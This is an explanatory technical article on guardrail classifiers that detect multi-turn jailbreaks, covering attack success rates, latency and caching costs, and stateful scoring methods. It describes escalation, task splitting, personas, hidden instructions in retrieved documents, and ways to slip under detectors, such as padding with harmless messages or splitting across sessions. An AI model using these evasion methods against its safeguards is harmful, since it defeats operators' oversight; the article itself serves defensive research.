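# Low-latency guardrail services that detect attacks spread over a conversation

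## What these services do and why a single message is not enough

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually run a second, smaller program beside it, called a guardrail service, which checks whether each piece of traffic to and from the model may pass. The service is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes (here harmless and harmful), and it runs separately from any safety training the main model received. It is meant to catch requests for things the operator forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or a payment to a stranger, including requests worded to get past the main model's refusals, which are called jailbreaks when they succeed.

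Many guardrails judge one message at a time, so they can miss a multi-turn attack, which tries to obtain forbidden output or actions through several messages that may each look harmless alone. To catch such an attack, the service has to consider earlier messages too, and it has only a fraction of a second to do so.

### One request, from the user and back

A chatbot's model typically keeps no memory between requests, so each time a user asks a question, the application sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the new question at the end. The model processes this text as tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones; 400 tokens are roughly 300 English words.

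The request passes through a proxy, a relay between the application and the model. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) lists Cloudflare AI Gateway, AWS Bedrock Guardrails and Azure AI Content Safety among the services that intercept requests there and enforce the operator's policy before the model receives anything. The classifier gives the text a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the suspicion of harm. If the score is below the operator's threshold, say 0.7, the request goes on to the model. Otherwise the service flags it, and the application refuses, warns the user or sends the case to a closer check. The service may also score the model's reply before the user reads it.

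A turn is one user message and the model's reply. When the model works as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system, each tool call and its result also count as a turn.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works: recall, the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Corll ran a pattern-matching proxy over 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of the harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Corll composed nearly all of the attacks from a stock of known phrases, so the recall does not predict performance on live traffic. These rates are per conversation and cannot be compared directly with per-turn rates. If its errors are independent, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns will raise at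 least one false alarm in 7.7% of harmless eight-turn conversations, since 1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077.

Latency is the time between sending a request and getting the answer. Engineers quote percentiles because an average hides the slow cases. The 99th percentile, or p99 latency, is the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed. A guardrail with a median of 20 milliseconds and a p99 of 300 milliseconds feels instant on most requests but sluggish on about one in a hundred. Chatbots usually show their replies as the model writes them, so users notice the time to first token, which is the delay before the first piece of the reply appears. A check that must finish before the model starts adds its full latency to that delay.

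### How harm can build up below the threshold

In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless requests and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. A user can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless and combine the answers. Reframing means repeating a refused request with a different justification. With an adopted persona, the user gets the model to play a character and addresses the request to that character. Attackers freely combine these methods. For agents, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adds the case of instructions hidden in a document that the agent retrieves, where no user message contains the attack.

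A check that sees only the current message is stateless; one that also uses earlier turns, or a stored summary of them, is stateful. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define exactly what the stateless kind misses. Let g(tᵢ) be the score of turn i on its own and τ the threshold for a single turn. The conversation as a whole breaks the policy, yet

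max g(tᵢ) < τ,

so even the highest-scoring turn passes. They add the condition that some other scoring function, which also receives the history, does cross a threshold of its own. This confines the definition to attacks that a better detector could have found in the text.

If eight turns score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 against a threshold of 0.7, all of them pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the last turn, but it would also flag legitimate messages, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about a poisoning. No threshold helps when the last message only refers back to earlier ones, because its own words contain nothing to score. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the guardrail vendor Highflame, attributes the error to stateless classifiers treating the current turn as if it contained everything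 needed for the decision. The paper's 210 test attacks had a median length of 7 turns and a maximum of 49.

Stateless checks can sometimes catch attacks spread over a conversation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a test on 500 synthetic five-turn conversations that escalate to an openly harmful last turn. One small classifier caught most of them only at that last turn, so it would have missed those attacks if the attacker had stopped one message earlier. Another flagged every conversation, typically by the second turn. But a program had written all 500 from the same template, and the template's stock phrases made them recognizable, whereas human attackers vary their wording more.

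The same classifier can also serve as a stateless check in one deployment and a stateful one in another, depending on what the operator sends it. *TRACE* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail model from Meta, as scoring individual messages in its original release, and adapts it by supplying the full conversation with instructions to consider where the requests are heading. Mishra and colleagues describe the first Llama Guard as classifying messages within a multi-turn chat format. The proxy already holds the history because the application sends it with every request. The main obstacle to using that history is having to process earlier turns again each time.

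Even the full conversation is not always enough to detect an attack. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, distinguishes monitors that inspect the current turn, those that inspect one session, and those that can link several sessions. An attacker who splits a task across separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere evades the first two types.

### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

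The largest recent comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's interface. The team sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

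| Model | Success, single prompts | Success, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

(The single-prompt rates for the three Nova models follow from the differences that Conley and Chang report.)

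Most models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts, sometimes by a wide margin. Amazon's Nova models did worse on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. Conley and Chang don't establish why Nova differed. The single prompts may have included many wordings that happen to work on Nova, since the team chose prompts partly for their high success rates. Whatever the cause, a low attack success rate on one kind of test is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

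The study tested models on their own, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have, so the rates do not show how many attacks a guardrail would have stopped. They are closer to a measure of the attacks a guardrail has to deal with. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it." In her view, the base model limits what any product built on it can achieve.

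Conley and Chang count success per attack, and their conversations average about 4.8 attacks, so the multi-turn column does not give the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Developers have since released successors to several of these models, so the size and direction of the gaps are more useful than the individual rates.

### Clever conversations, or just more attempts?

The obvious reading of such results is that conversation itself weakens a model's defences. Yang and colleagues argue for a plainer one in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025). In Corll's account of their work, a multi-turn attack is roughly equivalent to trying a single-turn attack again and again, and success after k attempts follows the curve

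S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck).

Here A is the ceiling, B sets how far below it the curve starts, and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Each further attempt helps a little less than the one before. The formula does not take into account what the earlier messages were about.

Extra attempts alone could produce some of Cisco's multi-turn rates. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time. About ten independent attempts at that rate would produce its multi-turn rate of 24.68%, and for Gemini 3 Pro it would take six or seven. This calculation is only a rough illustration, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against converting one kind of success rate into another because real attempts depend on one another and the two kinds of test use different attacks and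 judges. Extra attempts can also never *lower* an attacker's chance of success, so the Nova results show that the two halves of Cisco's test must differ in more than the number of tries. Separating the two readings would require repeated single prompts, but Conley and Chang tried each one only once.

Repeating a harmful request without changing its wording can often succeed, though the measured success rate depends heavily on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. The share was 80% and 50% according to two other automatic judges, and about 42% on manual inspection. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which compares multi-turn methods under common conditions, likewise reports that some of them lose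 much of their advantage when the attacker's search budget is limited.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Li and colleagues, who controlled for conversation length. On four models, they compared a direct request, the same request retried with minor rephrasing after each refusal, and gradual escalation over a comparable number of turns. Depending on the model, direct requests succeeded in 5% to 43% of cases, retries in 9% to 45%, and escalation in 44% to 96%. On GPT-4o, the rates were 12%, 18% and 71%, respectively. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the number of attempts, though all four models date from 2024.

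*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found that sending an attacker's full sequence of messages, rather than only the last one, made one family of attacks much more successful but did not help most others. The attacks came from a public contest that offered prize money for tricking an AI payment agent into sending money. Uchibeke's company, APort, which sells a system that authorises payments by AI agents, ran the contest. Uchibeke then replayed the 4,371 attacks in both ways on 14 newer models. At one policy level, one group of 103 attempts built on forged receipts accounted for 111 of the 113 forbidden transfers in the full replays.

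Both readings are probably right, then, but about different attacks, which place different requirements on a guardrail. If an attack consists of retries, even a stateless classifier has a chance to catch each one, and keeping even a little information about earlier messages helps a lot. Suppose the model complies with 3% of attempts, the classifier flags 80% of them, and the attacker tries ten times. With no guardrail, the attack succeeds 26% of the time. If the service blocks each flagged message but keeps no record of it, success falls to 5.8%. If the first flag ends the conversation, it falls to 0.7%, at least until the attacker opens a new one. These figures assume independent errors, which makes the guardrail look more effective than it is, because a message that got past the classifier once will probably get past it again with two words changed.

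Organised escalation may contain no suspicious messages to count, so the service has to interpret how the conversation develops. Corll's proxy accumulates suspicious phrases and did well on attacks that repeat them, but its recall was zero on two outside collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. Corll treats these attacks as out of scope for a method that matches patterns and does not interpret meaning, but an operator may still face them.

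### Delay, missed attacks and false alarms

Suppose the example service is a chatbot that handles 1,000 turns a second at its peak. A conversation lasts 8 turns of 400 tokens each, the first token of a reply arrives after 400 milliseconds, and one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. At peak, about 125 conversations end every second, including about one attack every eight seconds.

Corll estimates that using a language model as the classifier adds 100 to 500 milliseconds to a request. If the check has to finish before the main model starts, users of the example service wait 500 to 900 milliseconds for the first token instead of 400.

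A guardrail with the 90.8% recall of Corll's test would miss roughly one attack conversation every minute and a half. With the same test's false positive rate of 1.20%, it would also flag about three harmless conversations every two seconds. Because attacks are so rare, these false alarms would far outnumber the attacks it catches.

An operator can improve any one of these figures by making another worse. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless users but lets more attacks through. Giving the classifier the earlier turns can reduce both kinds of error, but by the eighth turn of the example conversation it must process 3,200 tokens instead of 400. A smaller classifier processes them faster but will usually make more mistakes.

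## Rereading the conversation at every turn

The simplest stateful guardrail receives the whole transcript at every turn. Since the proxy already holds the text, the service needs no memory of its own and no rule for deciding which earlier messages matter. But in a long conversation, most of its work is rereading messages it has already checked.

### How the cost grows

Suppose each turn adds n tokens. The first check covers n tokens, the next one 2n, and the check at turn T covers nT. Over the whole conversation, the number of tokens the classifier processes is

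n + 2n + … + nT = nT(T + 1)/2.

A stateless check processes nT tokens, so sending the full transcript at every turn multiplies the work by (T + 1)/2. In the example service, an ordinary conversation of 8 turns requires processing 14,400 tokens instead of 3,200, and one of 50 turns requires 510,000 instead of 20,000. A 50-turn conversation takes as much work as about 35 ordinary ones, so a few very long conversations can make up much of the total.

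At peak, the example service would have to process 1.8 million tokens a second, compared with 400,000 for a stateless check. The increase is much smaller for an operator whose users mostly ask a single question. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) describes request logs from two organisations, in which 34.3% and 26.1% of requests belonged to multi-turn sessions.

This count of the tokens submitted to the classifier leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its input. Within a single pass, the computation for attention grows with the square of the input's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, which come to 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million pairs in each layer of the model. In the example service,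 the check at the eighth turn covers eight times as many tokens as the first but 64 times as many pairs. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. In a model with billions of parameters, it usually exceeds the computation for attention at lengths of a few thousand tokens, so the token count is a fair guide to how much computation the example service needs.

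### What the extra text buys

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REDCODER*, compared the same guardrail with and without the conversation history. They built an attacking program that leads code-writing models, over several turns, to produce code with security flaws. The guardrail judged either each exchange on its own or the full conversation up to that point, and a refusal replaced any reply it flagged. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model still wrote vulnerable code.

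| What the guardrail judged | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guardrail) | 39.4% | 61.2% | 65.3% |
| Each exchange alone | 39.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Full history | 20.2% | 25.0% | 54.7% |

The guardrail achieved almost nothing when it judged each exchange alone. With the full history, it cut the rate by about half on CodeLlama, by more than that on CodeGemma, and by only about a sixth on Qwen2.5-Coder.

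The comparison favours the full history, though. Mo and colleagues had fine-tuned the guardrail on 800 multi-turn conversations from their own attack-generating process, labelling each history safe up to the first vulnerable reply and unsafe once it included that reply. Single exchanges were therefore unfamiliar input, and a guardrail trained on them might have caught more. In a separate test on 500 successful attacks, the fine-tuned guardrail detected 68.75% and the standard Llama Guard 3 detected 15.63%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from training on this kind of attack. Mo and colleagues also report no false positive rate, so some of the improvement may come from the guardrail refusing too much.

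*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports both missed attacks and false alarms. Its detector turns a text into a list of numbers and checks whether it lies closer to typical harmful examples or to typical harmless ones. Qiu and Li tested it on a collection whose attacks spread instructions in a word-substitution code over several messages. When the detector scored each user message alone, it missed 6.34% of the attack conversations and flagged 51.22% of the harmless ones. When it scored all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.23% and flagged 21.95%.

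Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, and an accumulated history looks more like a complete prompt than a single message does. Some of the gain from rereading the history may therefore come from a threshold that suited it better. About half of the harmless conversations contained toxic vocabulary by design, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

### Keeping the work already done

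The server can avoid most of the repetition if the classifier is a left-to-right language model. In such a model, the internal representation of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier representations. The server can store them in a prefix cache and process only the new tokens at the next turn. According to *When Fancy Eviction Fails*, servers typically store them in blocks of 16 tokens and can reuse a block as long as everything before it is identical.

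Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, set out the conditions under which a cached pass gives the same result as a fresh one, apart from rounding. Among other things, the model's weights, the token positions and all the preceding text, including any fixed instructions, must be the same. A guardrail therefore cannot reuse the main model's cache, since the two models have different weights. The layout of the guardrail's prompt also matters, because a timestamp above the transcript would invalidate the cached transcript at every turn, whereas an instruction below it would add only its own few tokens to the text that must be processed.

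With a perfect cache, the example service processes 400 new tokens at each turn and 3,200 per conversation, the same as a stateless check. Real systems can come close. *SARP* (2026) cites a finding that 95.7% of input tokens were already in the cache in recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. That figure is for the agents' main models, but a guardrail that receives the same growing history could in principle match it.

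Even with the cache, the model still has to compute attention over old text. At the eighth turn, it relates each of the 400 new tokens to the 2,800 before it. This takes little computation for conversations of this length.

Memory is a bigger problem. *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026) puts the cache for 10,000 tokens at about 1.4 GiB for Qwen3-8B, whose size is common among guard models. The server has to keep each conversation's cache while the user reads the reply and types the next message. If that takes 30 seconds, about 26,000 of the example service's conversations are waiting at any moment during the peak, with an average of 1,600 tokens each. Their caches would fill nearly 6,000 GiB, more than the combined memory of 70 GPUs with 80 GB each. Kfir and Kfir calculate that the designs they compare need between about 31,000 and 328,000 bytes per token, so the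 choice of model could cut this total to about a fifth or more than double it.

When memory runs short, the server deletes cached blocks, and as *PATTON* (2026) explains, it must recompute them if a later turn needs them. This makes a guardrail's response times uneven. The check at the eighth turn processes 400 tokens if the cache is still in memory and 3,200 if it isn't, and deletions are most likely at peak load. Some systems instead move caches to ordinary memory, to disk or to other machines, but then the server must reload them before the check can start.

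The next turn also has to reach a machine that can access the cache. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) proposes sending follow-up turns directly to the GPU that already holds the conversation. If a turn reaches a machine without access to the conversation's cache, the guardrail's fixed instructions may be the only reusable part. Other users' conversations help little, because most cache hits come from the same user or conversation (*Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving*, 2026).

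Many small classifiers cannot use a prefix cache because they are bidirectional encoders, which relate each token to the tokens after it as well as those before it. Each new message changes the representation of all earlier text, so the stored results are out of date.

Rereading is less of a problem with small encoders, because the compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. An encoder with 278 million parameters, the size that Hu and colleagues use, needs less than a fifth as much compute to reread all 14,400 tokens of the example conversation as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to read 3,200. Hu and colleagues also encode each message separately and then run a small second model over the results. The encoding of an earlier message never changes, so a service could store it and rerun only the second model.

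### Sending only part of the transcript

A sliding window limits token use by sending only the last few turns for each check. OpenAI's guardrails library sends ten by default. With a window of four turns, no check in the example service exceeds 1,600 tokens. This saves little in an eight-turn conversation, which uses 10,400 tokens instead of 14,400, but a 50-turn conversation uses 77,600 instead of 510,000.

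The classifier cannot detect attacks that depend on turns outside its window. If a user sets up a persona in the first turn and relies on it in the sixth, the window contains the request but not the setup that makes it harmful.

A window also stops the prefix cache from working. Once the window is full, it drops its oldest turn at every step, so the text begins differently each time. The stored results for the remaining turns are no longer valid, because the model computed them from text that included the dropped turn. The classifier has to process all 1,600 tokens again, whereas with the full transcript and a working cache it would process only 400. For a left-to-right model, the window can therefore take more computation than the full transcript, although it still needs less memory.

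Dropping several turns at once makes these full rereads less frequent. Other methods reuse stored text in a new position. Kfir and Kfir mention CacheBlend, which recomputes a fraction of the stored values to restore quality. None of these methods guarantees the same result as a fresh pass, so an operator who adopted one would have to retest the guardrail's threshold.

Rereading only a short window reduces these costs, and in one experiment it also detected attacks better than rereading the whole conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests a detector that computes how training the main model on a compliant answer to the user's text would change the model's weights, then compares that change with the one that unsafe prompts typically cause. The test used 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 real conversations as the harmless set. Results are reported as AUC, the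 probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.81 when the detector scored each user message separately and kept the highest score, 0.76 with windows of three messages, and 0.74 with all user messages together. Short windows did better than the full history even in conversations with seven or more user messages. The paper's explanation is that harmless text around a suspicious message dilutes the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B the order reversed and the full history did best, though with an AUC of only 0.59. Neither result can safely be applied to ordinary text classifiers, but Albrethsen and colleagues also found that some guard models did better on the last five turns than on the full history.

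Hu and colleagues at the security vendor Zscaler made another comparison, using 14,038 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, caught 36.2% of attacks when it received only the last four messages. It caught 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and decided by majority vote. The false positive rates were 3.4% and 3.2% of conversations, respectively. The instructions also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but access to older messages evidently helped a model without special training only a little. Zscaler's own detector, trained on 98,626 conversations, caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 2.8%.

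Many small encoders accept no more than 512 tokens, barely more than one turn of the example service, so they often impose a window whether or not the operator wants one. The software determines which part of a longer transcript is cut. If it keeps the beginning, the classifier may never receive the newest message, which is the one it is supposed to judge.

Hu and colleagues keep only the latest 24 messages (12 turns) and at most 256 tokens of each. The token limit cuts most of a long pasted document, including any harmful instruction near its end. Their test provides little evidence about the effect of dropping older messages, because half of its conversations had eight messages or fewer.

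A service can send the classifier the most relevant turns instead of the most recent ones. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets operators select the context that its guardrail checks. Automatic selection is harder, because the service must judge relevance before the classifier has seen the text. Kfir and Kfir point out a similar weakness in memory systems for personal assistants, where evidence outside the selected passages never reaches the model. If an attacker splits a task across several messages, the parts may share few words, so a search for messages similar to the current one could easily miss them.

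A safer variant encodes every message and trains the classifier to learn which ones to weight more heavily. This improves accuracy but saves no encoding work. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with a version that averaged the encoded messages. Averaging reduced recall from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised the false positive rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. Both versions used the same base encoder, so the difference comes from how they combined the messages.

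### Compressing the conversation into one prompt

Another way to shorten the input is to keep every turn but only part of each. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) adapts a technique that attackers used first, called M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), which rewrites a conversation as one prompt. Earlier work found that multi-turn attacks often remained effective in this form, and were sometimes more effective than the originals. Kim reasoned that if the short version preserves what makes an attack work, a guardrail could learn to recognise the attack from that version.

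The procedure discards the model's replies and copies the user's messages, word for word, into one of three templates. "Hyphenize" produces a bulleted list, "numberize" produces a numbered list, and "pythonize" produces a short piece of Python code in which each message is the value of a variable. The guard model then classifies the result as if it were a single prompt.

Kim fine-tuned three guard models with about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The training set had 779 conversations, which averaged 10.6 user messages each. About half were attacks. For comparison, Kim also trained each model on full conversations. The main test used 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks. The table shows the average recall over three training runs.

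| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphenize | Numberize | Pythonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The hyphenated list cut Qwen3Guard's input from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173, a reduction of 94.6%. Nearly all of this comes from leaving out the replies. At the same ratio, the example service would process about 770 tokens per conversation instead of 14,400, even with a check at every turn. The list grows only at its end, so a prefix cache still works and takes up about a twentieth of the space.

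The recall figures are much less convincing. Kim emphasises the 93.8% for Qwen3Guard, but this is the only one of nine combinations in which compression beat the full conversation. Replacing the hyphens with numbers reduced the same model's recall to 33.6%. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples probably gave unstable results, since the two lists contain the same messages and lost information can hardly explain so large a difference. Nemotron's recall with hyphens ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% between training runs, and when Kim trained Qwen3Guard on all three templates together, its recall with hyphens fell to 31.4%.

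Recall alone cannot show whether a guardrail is usable, since a model that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Kim gives no false positive rate for the main test, but does give one for a smaller test with 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. In the smaller test, Llama Guard had a recall of 98.0% with every template and flagged only one or two of the harmless conversations. It caught less than a quarter of the attacks in the main test, so its performance depends heavily on the kind of attack.

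Training on compressed conversations also takes fewer tokens. Kim counts 169,153 for the compressed version and 15.7 million for full conversations, a 93-fold difference. Part of the larger figure comes from generating replies for attack collections that contain only user messages. Another part comes from training on every partial conversation, one for each turn, which gives the same kind of sum as nT(T + 1)/2. The compressed version uses one sample per finished conversation. This may make the model less reliable in a live service, which has to judge unfinished conversations at every turn.

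The most serious objection is that the guardrail discards the model's replies. A message such as "now add the missing details" is hard to interpret without the reply it refers to. Kim assumes that users' messages carry most of the harmful intent, but acknowledges that the guardrail may miss signs that the model has begun to comply.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested human-written attacks and 149 successful automated ones that escalate gradually. In the automated attacks, the harmful content typically appears in the model's replies. Given all the user messages but none of the replies, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.19 on these attacks, far below chance, which means it usually scored them as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. Llama Guard had no special training for this format, so the result does not directly refute Kim's method, but training is unlikely to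 help a guardrail find evidence that the compressed text leaves out.

In agents, a list of user messages also leaves out the results of tool calls, including any retrieved document with hidden instructions.

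## Carrying a small record of risk from turn to turn

A guardrail can avoid rereading altogether if it processes only the newest turn and combines the result with a stored record of the earlier ones. In the example service, it would process at most 3,200 tokens per conversation, as a stateless check does, and would need no prefix cache. The record can be a few running scores, a list of numbers that a neural network updates, or a graph of the things the user has mentioned. All of these discard most of each turn before anyone can tell whether a later turn will make the discarded part important.

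### Adding up scores

The average score of the messages so far, the most obvious record, hides a late rise. If seven messages score 0.05 and the eighth scores 0.9, the average is 0.16. The conversation passes, although a stateless check with a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the last message. Giving later messages more weight helps only a little because, as Corll points out, no weighted average can exceed the highest score in it. In the kind of attack that Mishra and colleagues define, every message scores below the threshold, so the average does too.

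A plain sum of the scores can cross the threshold, but it can also do so in a harmless conversation that is long enough. Most classifiers give even a harmless message a score slightly above zero. At 0.05 per message, the sum reaches 0.7 at the fourteenth message.

Corll's formula, Peak + Accumulation, starts from the highest score and adds to it when suspicious messages recur or vary. Each user message or tool result gets points for the kinds of suspicious phrase it contains: 0.5 for telling the model to take on an unrestricted role, 0.4 for planting an instruction for later, and 0.3 each for claiming someone's authorisation and for probing the model's limits. These points make up the message's own score, which cannot exceed 1. The score of the conversation is

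S = min(1, P + ρm + δ(c − 1) + βₑ + βᵣ),

and the proxy blocks the request if S is 0.7 or more. The terms are:

- P is the highest score of any single message.
- m is the share of messages that matched at least one phrase, and ρ, set to 0.45, is the weight given to persistence.
- c is the number of different kinds of phrase matched so far, and δ is 0.15. The term is zero if nothing has matched.
- βₑ is 0.2 if the scores have risen at every step over the last three or more messages, and otherwise zero.
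- βᵣ is 0.7 if at least three successive pairs of user messages are near copies of each other, and otherwise zero. Two messages count as near copies if more than half of all their distinct three-word sequences occur in both.

The last term alone is enough to block a user who keeps retrying the same request. It could also block a programmer who pastes four slightly different versions of the same code.

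Suppose a user sends five messages. In the second, the user claims to have an administrator's permission, and in the fifth, the user asks the model to remember something for later. The other three match none of the guardrail's patterns.

| Message | Own score | P | 0.45m | 0.15(c − 1) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.450 |
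| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.15 | 0.730 |

The proxy blocks the fifth message, although no message scored above 0.4 and the average score is only 0.14. The block may be wrong, since an office worker with an ordinary request could easily write both phrases. An attacker could also get past the formula by sending more harmless messages, which lower m. Two more before the last message would have reduced the final score to 0.68.

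This formula produced the 90.8% recall and the 1.20% false positive rate in Corll's test. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from phrases in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, and the other nine were written by hand. Of the 579, 179 repeat one kind of phrase, 300 combine several, and 100 escalate after a harmless opening. Almost all of the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the false alarms included role-play and fiction with authority figures. Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only one kind of phrase, worth 0.3 points, and did not repeat it often enough. The other 15 began with harmless messages that diluted the score.

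The results depend heavily on how Corll built the attacks. When ρ rises from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumps from 77.4% to 89.8%. An attack that matches a 0.3-point phrase in every message scores 0.3 + ρ, so all such attacks cross the threshold of 0.7 together when ρ reaches 0.4. Real attacks are unlikely to score so uniformly. Corll states that the tuning and the final test used separate data, but the chart of the tuning runs lists 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the same counts as in the final test. If the two sets were the same, the published rates are somewhat optimistic.

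### Subtracting what is normal

A sum works much better if the service subtracts the score that a harmless turn would typically have. This is the idea behind CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a method from the 1950s for detecting when a process has changed. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations. They convert the risk score r of each turn to log-odds, Λ = log(r/(1 − r)), and update a running total:

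Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The total G cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless opening does not offset risk from later turns. The service raises an alarm when G reaches a chosen limit.

If harmless turns typically score 0.05, κ is about −2.94. For eight turns that score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the total is 0 after the first turn, 3.1 after the fourth, 7.0 after the sixth and 11.9 after the eighth. If every turn scores 0.05, the total stays at 0. Real scores fluctuate, though, and because the total cannot go below zero, chance rises accumulate in long conversations. Setting κ a little above the harmless average counteracts this, but it also slows detection.

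Yan and colleagues compared their system with a version that lacked the running total. Adding the running total reduced the share of harmless conversations flagged from 13.8% to 7.9%. It also lowered recall from 93.8% to 88.7% and delayed alarms, so part of the improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations overall. A rate of 7.9% would still mean about ten false alarms a second in the example service. The system also takes its scores from the main model's internal activations, which operators can read only if they run the model themselves.

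Errors in the individual scores carry over into any running total. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that prompts a language model to rate each request from 1 to 5, then combines the ratings over time. The paper tries several wordings of the prompt to make the ratings more reliable. One tells the model that sensitive keywords alone do not indicate risk, and another instructs it to give both a harmless and a harmful reading of the request before choosing a rating.

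Adding more signals does not necessarily help either. Mishra and colleagues track how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often. They tested a weighted sum of the three on 240 conversations in which attacks and harmless examples had the same length and similar topics. With weights set by hand, the AUC was 0.60, little better than guessing. On attacks that gradually collect facts about a person, it was 0.16. Many of the harmless counterparts were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more names that the software recognised, so they scored as more suspicious than the attacks.

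On the same conversations, a small neural network that received these signals and five other numbers per turn had an AUC of 0.99. A simpler network that kept only the highest value of each signal reached 0.79. This is a good reason to learn from data how to combine the turns, at least when the attacks a service faces resemble those in the training set.

### How DeepContext works

DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built at Highflame, learns its record from the text of the messages. At each turn, it takes three steps.

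First, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small bidirectional encoder, converts the new user message into a list of 1,024 numbers, eₜ. The encoder has learned to give more weight to the words that matter for detecting attacks.

Next, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network designed to process sequences one item at a time, combines eₜ with the record from the previous turn, hₜ₋₁. It computes a proposed new record, h̃ₜ, and mixes it with the old one:

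hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ.

The record is a list of 2,048 numbers. Each has its own update gate, zₜ, a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old number the new one replaces. The reset gate sets how much of the old record goes into the proposal. The network computes both gates from eₜ and hₜ₋₁, so the message affects how much of the old record is kept.

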